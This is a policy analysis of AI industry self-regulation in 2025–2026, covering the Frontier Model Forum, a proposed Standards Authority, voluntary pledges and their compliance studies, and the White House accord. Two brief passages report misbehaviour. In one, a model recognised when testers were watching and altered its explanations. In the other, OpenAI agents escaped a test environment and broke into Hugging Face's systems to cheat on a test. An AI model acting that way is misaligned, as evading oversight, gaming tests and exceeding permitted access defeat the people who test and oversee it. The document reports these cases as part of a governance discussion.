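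Business models do not fully explain which companies joined which body. Google and Microsoft have also released open-weight models, though not their most capable ones, and Meta joined the Forum in 2024 while staying in the Alliance. Meta could belong to both because neither required it to change how it released its models, whereas a demanding rule on open release would have forced it to choose.

### Trust first, rules later?

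Critics of the Forum usually object that it issues no binding rules. Its membership criteria apply when a company joins, and it can't stop a release, inspect a laboratory or fine a member. The Forum doesn't claim these powers in its published mandate, where it promises to identify good practice, support research and standards, and help people share information.

The Forum's defenders can reply that measurement and trust have to come before rules. A rule against releasing a model with dangerous biological capabilities is useless until somebody can measure those capabilities, and competitors won't share their worst vulnerabilities until they trust the channel. Meserole made a similar case in June 2026, urging policymakers to strengthen existing information channels because building on trusted relationships would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch".

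The Forum's order of work is reasonable, and it has made progress on the early steps. It helped to fund a virology test, described a common threshold and got six competitors to sign a confidentiality arrangement that they apparently use. But its members have not committed to the later steps. They could have agreed, for example, to publish whether each new model crosses the biological threshold, or to let an outsider confirm it. Either step would require no more trust than sharing jailbreaks, but it would expose a member to embarrassment or delay. After three years, that risk is a likelier obstacle than a lack of shared methods.

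By September 2026, three of the Forum's four founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were planning a separate body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's reporting, says the new body is meant to have more power to act than the Forum and to be able to take a direct part in testing. The reports don't explain why the three companies didn't give the Forum these powers, but the Forum's design suggests some reasons.

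One is Meta. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. Meta has one of the six seats on the Forum's board. Turning the Forum into a regulator would have meant persuading Meta, outvoting it or driving it out, and any of these could have damaged the information sharing that already worked. Meta's position doesn't explain why Microsoft, the Forum's fourth founder, is absent from the plan, and the reports give no reason.

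Money is another. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose proposal in July 2026 led to the plan, wrote that funding "would need to be substantial" to attract technical talent and pay for the computing that large-scale tests require. The Forum's $3 million a year would cover little of that. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the new body's reported tasks also include setting standards for certifying outside auditors. A business association whose directors all work for the companies under audit would have trouble convincing people that its certificates were credible.

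A new organisation can fix these problems only if its founders give it money, powers and independence that they never gave the Forum. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the Forum was doubtful and remarked that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another institution.

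## The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a self-regulator planned in 2026

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is a proposed American body that would set safety standards for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic worked on the plan in 2026 and hoped to open it by the end of that year or early in 2027. It would have a much broader role than the Partnership on AI or the Frontier Model Forum. But the original idea was for the government to supervise it, and the three companies went ahead after the plan for supervision failed.

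### From Hassabis's essay to a plan without the government

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI work until the following month, published an essay calling for an American body to test advanced AI models before companies release them. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, describes his design as a public-private partnership. The industry would fund it, the government would oversee it, and its staff would be "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives".

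Bloomberg reported the same month that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was considering an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, similar to FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 23 July, that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a regulator.

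李, relaying what unnamed people told The Information, writes that the White House drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan, summarising the same reporting, writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations may be right, since officials who already had doubts would have listened to two of the country's best-known technology executives.

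The evidence about the two men is uneven. Politico reported that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea in a private phone call. Huang spoke publicly, but about warnings of AI catastrophe, not the draft order. The Straits Times quotes him at a conference on 14 September calling such predictions irresponsible and "not grounded on science". Both men had business reasons to object. Tests before release could delay Meta's models, and slower AI development could reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

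After the order stalled, the White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had wanted a supervisor, to agree on standards among themselves before the government took any further part. In mid-September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN that the companies had no consensus on what the standards should be and that their leaders should meet immediately to work some out alongside the government.

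The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun discussions before 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies intended to proceed without government oversight.

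OpenAI's confirmation is on the record. CNN had its own unnamed sources for the talks, one of whom said the talks would continue with or without the administration. Almost everything else, including the Authority's name, its launch date, its functions and the candidates to lead it, rests on the people who spoke to The Information, even though many outlets have repeated it.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Plan reported in September 2026 |
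|---|---|---|
| Oversight | US government | None |
| Money | Mostly from the industry | Undisclosed, but the founders are the likely payers |
| Staff | Independent experts and open-source representatives | Undisclosed, apart from possible candidates for senior posts |
| Testing before release | The body runs the tests | The body sets standards for outside testers and may run its own tests |
| Basis | Hassabis's own essay | Mostly unnamed sources |

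### What the Authority would do

Under the working group's plan, as 李 describes it, the Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out what the companies' existing safety promises require, and certify auditors.

AI developers now largely choose their own tests, a problem that common tests would fix. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the rate of misaligned outcomes in an internal test of computer use had fallen to 3.4%, from 18.8% for an earlier model. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model had begun to recognise when testers were watching and to change its explanations to suit them. Nobody can compare the 3.4% with a figure that Google or Anthropic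 obtained from a different test. A shared test would allow that comparison, although models that behave better when they detect a test could still distort the results.

The reporting rules would cover both safety and security incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test. A useful rule would specify in advance what counts as an incident, how quickly the company must report it and who receives the report. The recipient matters especially for a body without government backing. If reports stay inside the Authority, competitors might learn of an accident without the public knowing. The Frontier Model Forum treats incident reporting as separate from its own exchange of warnings, so the Authority would at least fill a gap.

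Existing promises need precise definitions because companies can interpret them in their own favor. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access much like an employee's. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes what the companies have done but thinks evaluators aren't getting full access, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Without an agreed definition of "employee-like" access, it is hard to show that a company has broken its promise.

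The Authority would certify auditors, like the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues proposed. But they wanted a government to approve that body's standards, and the September plan doesn't include government approval.

The reports don't explain what the Authority could do to a company that failed a test or hid an incident. FINRA can threaten brokers with expulsion because American law generally requires them to belong, but a developer that left the Authority could keep selling its models. The Authority could refuse it a certificate, but this would hurt the developer only if customers, insurers or officials had started asking for one.

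### The overlap with the government's testing centre

The US Department of Commerce has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that already does some of the work the Authority might take on. By late September, the working group had not decided whether the Authority should run safety and capability tests itself. Some members reportedly thought CAISI might lack the resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need, and wanted to add to the tests it already runs. The group had not settled how to divide the work or avoid duplication.

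The government also has a voluntary review scheme, under which companies can submit their latest models up to 30 days before release. The White House has not published which models are eligible or how the review works, so outsiders can't tell how much testing the Authority would duplicate.

The simplest division would have the Authority write the standards and the centre run the tests. This keeps the companies out of the testing, but a small public centre could become a bottleneck. If it can test four models a year and developers finish ten, six must wait or go untested. Letting the Authority run tests as well would add capacity, but the companies would then be paying its testers.

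It could also produce conflicting results. Suppose the centre finds that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and the Authority's testers find that it does not. If neither result binds the company, it can release the model and cite the result it prefers. An agreement on who does what would need a rule for this case, and the safest rule would be to accept the worse result until both teams had explained the difference.

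A shortage of public money makes private tests easier to justify, but it also leaves the government less able to check whether those tests are any good. Hassabis's version would have needed a competent public supervisor even with industry funding.

### Who counts as a frontier developer?

The Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, so its founders could define "frontier". 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the first assessments because the definition is still vague. The standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold. The working group had not decided who could join.

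It's surprising that open-weight developers might be left out, because their best models are close to the leading ones. Tom's Hardware cites a September report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which put the gap between leading closed American models and their open-weight competitors at just over four months. A model four months behind the leader should normally pass the Frontier Model Forum's 12-month test. To exclude the best open-weight models, the Authority would therefore need either a narrower definition than the Forum's or a practical reason for starting with the companies that volunteered. Zuckerberg's opposition would be such a reason in Meta's case, though the reports don't cite it as one.

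The choice of threshold matters because testing takes a much larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. If a full set of tests costs $10 million, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and 5% for one with sales of $200 million. A low threshold covers more of the models that could do harm, but it could also drive a small developer out of the market. Raising it spares that developer but leaves capable models untested, and their makers then benefit from the founders' efforts without contributing.

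The content of a standard can also exclude a company. For example, open-weight developers could not meet a requirement to withdraw a model after a serious incident.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, objected mainly to how the large companies were going about self-regulation. In the blog post of 13 September in which he accused them of forming a cartel, he agreed that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". He wrote before the details of the Authority came out, but they offer little reassurance to a company in Cohere's position. It could have no say in a standard now and still have to meet it in two years, either because its models cross the threshold or because customers want the certificate. Some people in the industry reportedly also worry that the Authority could keep competitors,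 especially open-weight developers, out of standard-setting.

The founders could reply that three companies will agree on a first standard much faster than thirty, and that it is fairer to try out expensive tests on the richest companies first. Those arguments justify starting with a small group, but not keeping outsiders from commenting or voting on rules that will later apply to them. In July, Hassabis wanted open-source representatives on the staff, which would solve part of the problem, but it is unclear whether the founders have kept that idea.

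### The founders' case

When CNN asked about the talks in September, the three companies declined to comment or didn't respond. The case for the Authority therefore comes mainly from their leaders' separate statements.

They think safety standards are urgent and governments are slow. In June, Amodei contrasted the speed of AI development with a "slow and rickety policy apparatus", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In the following months, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the executive order stalled, and Congress made slow progress before the November elections. A private body can begin work as soon as its members agree, and lawmakers can adopt its standards later, as American regulators did with the toy makers' safety standard.

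Cooperation also reduces the competitive risk of being cautious. A developer that spends two extra months on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, but if every member spends the two months, none loses ground to another. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in early September that shared safety standards and international coordination "need to be priorities now". He said OpenAI was discussing concrete standards with outside organisations and would have more to share in the coming months.

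Amodei (2026) believes that competition can raise standards as well as lower them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others copy it to keep up. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This is his own account, and the approach probably works best for practices that attract staff. A long delay to a profitable product is harder to spread by example, so an agreed standard would help most there.

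The founders also have the money and the expertise that large-scale tests need. Even Johnson said that Congress, which would have to write a law, was "obviously less qualified" than the developers to understand the details.

The plan's history also counts in the companies' favour. They first sought a body with federal oversight, which would have been an odd request if they wanted to avoid supervision. A cynic could answer that they wanted government backing because it might have bound their competitors too, which a private body cannot do. But a federal supervisor could also have ruled against the founders, and they were apparently willing to take that risk.

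Urgency and the need for expertise support setting up a private body quickly. They are much weaker reasons to let the founding companies control it, because neither requires the companies to have the final vote. The companies could fund the Authority and lend it engineers while outsiders decided what counts as a pass.

### Writing the test and sitting it

The founders would write standards for their own products. Suppose the Authority has to choose a pass mark for a test of how reliably a model refuses to help with biological weapons, and each founder has one vote. Before voting, each runs the test on its next model, and the scores are 72, 75 and 81. A pass mark of 70 would delay none of the models, while 80 would delay two. The two companies with lower scores can get the lower mark without conspiring if each votes for a mark that its own model can reach.

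The company that scored 81 might prefer a standard of 80, since this would delay two competitors. Rivalry can therefore raise a standard, which is one advantage of including competitors in the decision. But in this example the stricter company has only one of three votes. It may also have the weaker model next year, and if it expects to need leniency then, it has a reason to offer it now.

If the three founders share the costs equally, each departure would remove a third of the budget, so the staff would know that a harsh decision could drive a founder out and put their jobs at risk. The companies would also influence which auditors get certified, and an auditor that wanted to keep its certificate might hesitate to embarrass them.

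The people under discussion for senior posts bring ties of their own. 李 lists four possible leaders:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist

The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. The working group had not formally approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer have been under consideration.

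Christiano has the most direct ties. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which links him to a company that the Authority would judge, and he advises CAISI, the government centre whose work the Authority might duplicate. Barnes founded and runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. If METR wanted to audit the Authority's members, she would be advising the body that decides whether METR qualifies. Friedberg is an investor, which raises the question of whether he holds stakes in AI companies. Krishnan and Prabhakar would bring political connections, which might help the Authority survive a change of president.

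None of this suggests wrongdoing, and very few people understand frontier models but have never worked with the companies. An adviser can also disclose a tie and withdraw from a particular decision. The three founders can't use that remedy because they all have a stake in nearly every standard, and if they all withdrew, nobody would be left to vote unless the Authority had independent directors.

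### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Some critics suspect that the companies want safety rules to protect their own position. In September, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had two consecutive profitable quarters. Stan mentions Bill Gates and former Meta executive Nick Clegg among the recent critics of self-regulation by AI companies.

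Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, sees a similar conflict of interest, though he told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable because customers can run cheaper open-weight models on their own computers and adapt them. Many of those models come from China, which makes it harder to separate safety concerns from commercial interests when Amodei calls for tighter limits on China's access to chips, or when OpenAI reportedly backs a similar push in Congress.

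Karpf thinks Anthropic has a lead to protect, while von Thun thinks the leading companies could lose theirs. A company in either position has a motive to favour rules, so almost any developer that supports them will look self-interested. To find out whether a rule protects the leaders, it is more useful to ask which companies it would slow down than why a developer supports it.

The first assessments would mostly slow the founders. If Mozilla's estimate is right and the leading closed models are about four months ahead, a 60-day delay that applied only to them would use up roughly half of their lead, which would make it a poor way to protect the founders' market position.

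The charge becomes more serious if the standards spread. Large customers might require a certificate, or a government might write the Authority's standards into law, and a small developer would then face costs that the founders had already paid. The companies' early sacrifice doesn't guarantee that the scheme will be fair later. That depends largely on whether smaller companies can help write the standards before they become hard to avoid, and on whether fees rise with a company's size.

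### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026, neither the Authority's launch nor the appointment of a chief executive or chair had been confirmed. There were also no reports that it had collapsed. The companies had aimed to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, so it was not yet late.

Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia still appeared together on 4 December at Buckingham Palace, where King Charles III presented a set of principles for AI. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles call for developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but are not meant to shape a future regulatory system. Their most prominent supporter from the technology industry was Hassabis, who is now chair of Google DeepMind and has said he will spend more time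 on policy. The British government hopes to use its G20 presidency to gather a group of countries willing to regulate. Such a group could eventually provide some of the public backing that the Authority lacks in the United States.

### Amodei's argument for a law

On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the Authority's three founders, argued in an essay that voluntary action wasn't enough. The essay outlines federal legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and control over the pace of development across the industry.

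Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei argues that one careless company can endanger the public even if Anthropic and the others behave safely, and that only a legal requirement can ensure that every company complies.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year and a careless one has a 20% chance. If there are five developers and all are careful, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. If one is careless, it rises to 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.80, or about 23%, and most of that risk comes from the careless company. If all five are careless, it is 1 − 0.80⁵, or about 67%. Voluntary restraint by four companies therefore cuts the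 risk from about 67% to 23%, which fits Amodei's description of self-regulation as incomplete rather than useless.

Under his proposal, government agencies or outside organisations they license would test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, or even its internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The Authority, or the auditors it certifies, might one day do some of this testing under licence, which would restore some of the public supervision in Hassabis's original design.

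Anthropic would apparently accept a much longer delay under a legal rule that also bound its competitors than it plans to adopt voluntarily. Amodei suggests that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), but the company's own planned trial uses a wait of 14 days. Anthropic has accepted some delay alone, postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment.

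Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they have complied. He also welcomed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that several companies signed in September. He was already asking for binding regulation in June, a month before Hassabis published his proposal, so his call for a law doesn't mean that Anthropic had given up on the Authority.

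A law would cover companies that refuse to join a voluntary body, but it wouldn't necessarily improve the tests or reports. Thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but suspects that an unwilling company could game any requirement. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy California's frontier AI law while using a different one in practice. Whether the rules are voluntary or legally required, someone has to read the reports and be free to reject them.

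The November elections made a law more likely, because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has called AI a top priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may cooperate. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto anything that passes and thinks Congress is unlikely to have enough votes to override the veto.

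## Company pledges with no body to enforce them

AI companies' joint safety commitments are mostly pledges until Congress passes a law or the Standards Authority opens. A pledge is a text with a list of signatories. No staff monitor the signatories, no membership rule lets them expel a company that ignores the text, and no judge decides whether a company has broken it.

These gaps make a pledge easy to start and very hard to end. It can't run a deficit, as the Partnership on AI did, and a company that stops complying doesn't need to resign. A pledge usually stalls quietly, when the signatories do what they would have done anyway. Nobody is responsible for checking whether this has happened, so academics and campaigners have mostly taken on the job.

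### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights (a model's trained parameters), reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-made sound and images, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The other two commitments were to research societal risks and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

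The companies intended to follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticises the design of the commitments because nobody created a way to monitor whether the companies followed them.

Twenty companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, signed a pledge around the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. This commitment is much firmer than the Frontier Model Forum's entry test, which requires only reviews that might delay a release. But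 each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can keep the promise by setting them high.

Eight of the twenty companies that signed the pledge, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a framework by late 2025. They faced no consequences under the pledge because it includes no penalties.

### How well companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues checked the White House commitments against the companies' public records. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practice more broadly and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

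| Study | Subject | Method | Overall result | Among the weakest items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 signatories of the White House commitments | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Mean 53%, from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) | Security of model weights |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks published after Seoul | 65 weighted criteria | Median 18%, from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) | Letting outside evaluators report without interference |
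| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies in the US, China and Europe | Grades from seven reviewers, based on 37 indicators | From C+ (Anthropic) to F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) | Keeping control of far more capable systems |

For each company and indicator, two members of Wang's team independently looked for evidence, published by the company by the end of 2024, that it had done what it promised. A company got one point if they found evidence and none otherwise. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, which left it unclear, for example, what a company must do to "advance privacy".

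A low score may only mean that a company did not disclose what it had done, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. This matters most for the security of model weights, because a company has good reason not to describe its security measures. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on that commitment. The study's abstract gives the average as 17%. The body of the paper gives 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no full marks the average could not exceed 21%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two of the three points, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

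High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-made sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically. All sixteen companies published their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. The study therefore can't show how much the pledge changed companies' behaviour. Partly to make this effect clearer, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report afterwards on what they did for each commitment.

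The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Joining the Forum helped most of them earn a point for exchanging information about risks, but that indicator is worth only about 3 percentage points. More of the gap probably comes from which companies are members. All six belonged to the first group of signatories, and the researchers suspect that this group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

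Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, examined what companies had committed to do, whereas Wang's team looked for evidence of what they had done. They took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a firm promise more credit than a phrase like "may consider". A company that copied the best passage from every competitor would have scored 54%, three times the median. So the low scores don't simply reflect an impossible standard, though the researchers admit that their standard is ambitious.

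All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. None scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger it had not already listed. They did better on procedures for deciding whether to proceed with a model, where ten scored at least 50%. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third, which is a possible conflict of interest.

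A good framework doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), even though the company's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

The Future of Life Institute's grades show less clearly whether companies kept their promises, because some of the companies graded, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the Seoul commitments. The institute's reviewers weighed public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The best grade for existential safety, the institute's term for keeping control of far more capable systems, was a D+, and six companies failed.

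Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received an F, told Axios that the approach penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. Both points are reasons to treat the grades cautiously, but they matter less for the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development near a danger threshold, because anyone can check that finding by comparing the old policies with the new ones.

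### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, were not among the signatories. The accord is 308 words long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its four main points, under which each company agreed to:

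1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways
2. empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
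4. have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive the reports.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (Los Angeles Times) reports that the White House didn't answer directly when the Associated Press asked how the administration would monitor the companies. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several signatories, but that inquiry concerns dangers to consumers and began before the accord.

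Officials and the six companies met on 3 December to discuss putting the accord into practice. CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster, lists the dates that the White House announced:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Each company announces a process for putting its internal controls in place |
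| 31 January 2027 | An independent board committee meets to review compliance with the accord |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls are in place |

The dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which gave outsiders no clear time to check on progress. By February 2027 anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is and whether its committee has met. However, the companies "committed" to having minimum standards by the deadline but will only "aim" to hold the board meeting. They set no date for finishing an audit or publishing a report.

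A larger weakness is that each company sets its own standard and hires its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what its controls are intended to do. A company that plans to review 1% of its agents' sessions for attempted break-ins, and does so, would pass just like a company that plans to review all of them and does, even though the first could miss almost every attack.

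The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could eventually narrow such differences. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reads this clause as something like informal permission to coordinate, which the administration could take back. The planned Standards Authority might provide a common test, but only three of the six signatories are founding it.

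The accord probably attracted companies that disagree about joint rules because it sets no common standard. Even Mark Zuckerberg, who rejects coordinated standards, praised it as a "significant positive step". He gave up nothing by doing so, because the text begins by making each company responsible for its own technology, as he wanted.

Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the 2023 commitments at least had specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. That is fair, but the accord adds auditors and board committees, which the earlier pledge didn't require. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that even outside evaluators can come under undue pressure when the companies hire them. Stelling and colleagues gave zero scores for non-interference, so that may be the first place to look for such pressure. To reassure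 critics, a company could publish its contract with the auditor, including any terms that let the company edit or withhold the findings.

### Promises that depend on competitors

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

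A promise to pause only while well ahead loses most of its force in a close race. Suppose three developers each agree to pause at a dangerous capability, but only while they are at least six months ahead. If two months separate each from the next, none of them has to pause. If one later gets eight months ahead, only that company has to pause, and it can resume after about two months, when its lead falls below six.

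The condition has a serious argument in its favor, since the public gains little from one developer's pause if a careless competitor carries on. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise, and the sentence quoted from the Seoul commitments makes no exception for a company with rivals close behind. No government or fellow signatory had to approve the change. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse it and says some of the other companies that softened their pause promises also cited competitors.

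In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for competitors to agree. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged that his company would match it, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Competition seems to have raised the standard in this case, or at least the number of companies promising to meet it, though admitting a few evaluators burdens a company far less than a pause would.

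Neither company has publicly shown that it has fully kept this promise. In October OpenAI told the Associated Press it was "finalizing contracts" with outside safety assessors, and Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators. Neither company named an evaluator or gave a start date in the statements reported by the Los Angeles Times. Thezvi's later complaint about limited access suggests that some work had begun. It also shows a problem with promising to match another company, since OpenAI can offer the same partial access as Anthropic and truthfully claim to have matched it.

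### The Dumfries House Principles

The principles that King Charles III presented on 4 December 2026 are looser than any of these pledges. They are named after the Scottish house where he gathered AI leaders in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that brings together American and European leaders, then ran the confidential discussions that produced the text. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes ten principles, including that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans must always stay in control.

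Attending the launch commits the AI companies to less than signing would. George Osborne of OpenAI said that developers have a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". This is stronger than anything in the White House accord, but nobody can check it because it has no thresholds or dates. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said the next steps should be to make clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and to test and monitor systems as they change, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

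### Can a pledge harden into law?

Supporters of pledges value their speed. The White House accord came within weeks of the failure to agree on an executive order, and its first deadlines fall about three months after the signing. Wang and colleagues, who criticise the 2023 commitments, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, focus on something other than legal risk and use the same approach in several countries. The Seoul commitments included American, European and Chinese companies when no law could have covered them all.

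Supporters also argue that a pledge prepares the way for a law, but this is far from automatic. The 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulation arrived, but more than three years later Congress has not passed a law that covers the same issues. David Robinson, who recently left a leading position on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" when companies produce new generations of models within weeks.

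The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework did become law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one, whether or not they signed the pledge, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. In the European Union, a developer can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires a framework that meets set criteria. Stelling and colleagues described both sets of rules in December 2025, only 19 months after Seoul.

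But the promise not to develop or deploy an unsafe model did not become as binding. California's penalty depends heavily on what the company wrote in its framework. Suppose one developer writes that it "will" pause when a model crosses a threshold, while another writes that it "may consider" pausing. If both release models that cross the threshold, the first has broken its framework and risks a fine, but the second probably hasn't. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer the weaker wording. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small for the largest developers, since a company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in that much about every ten minutes.

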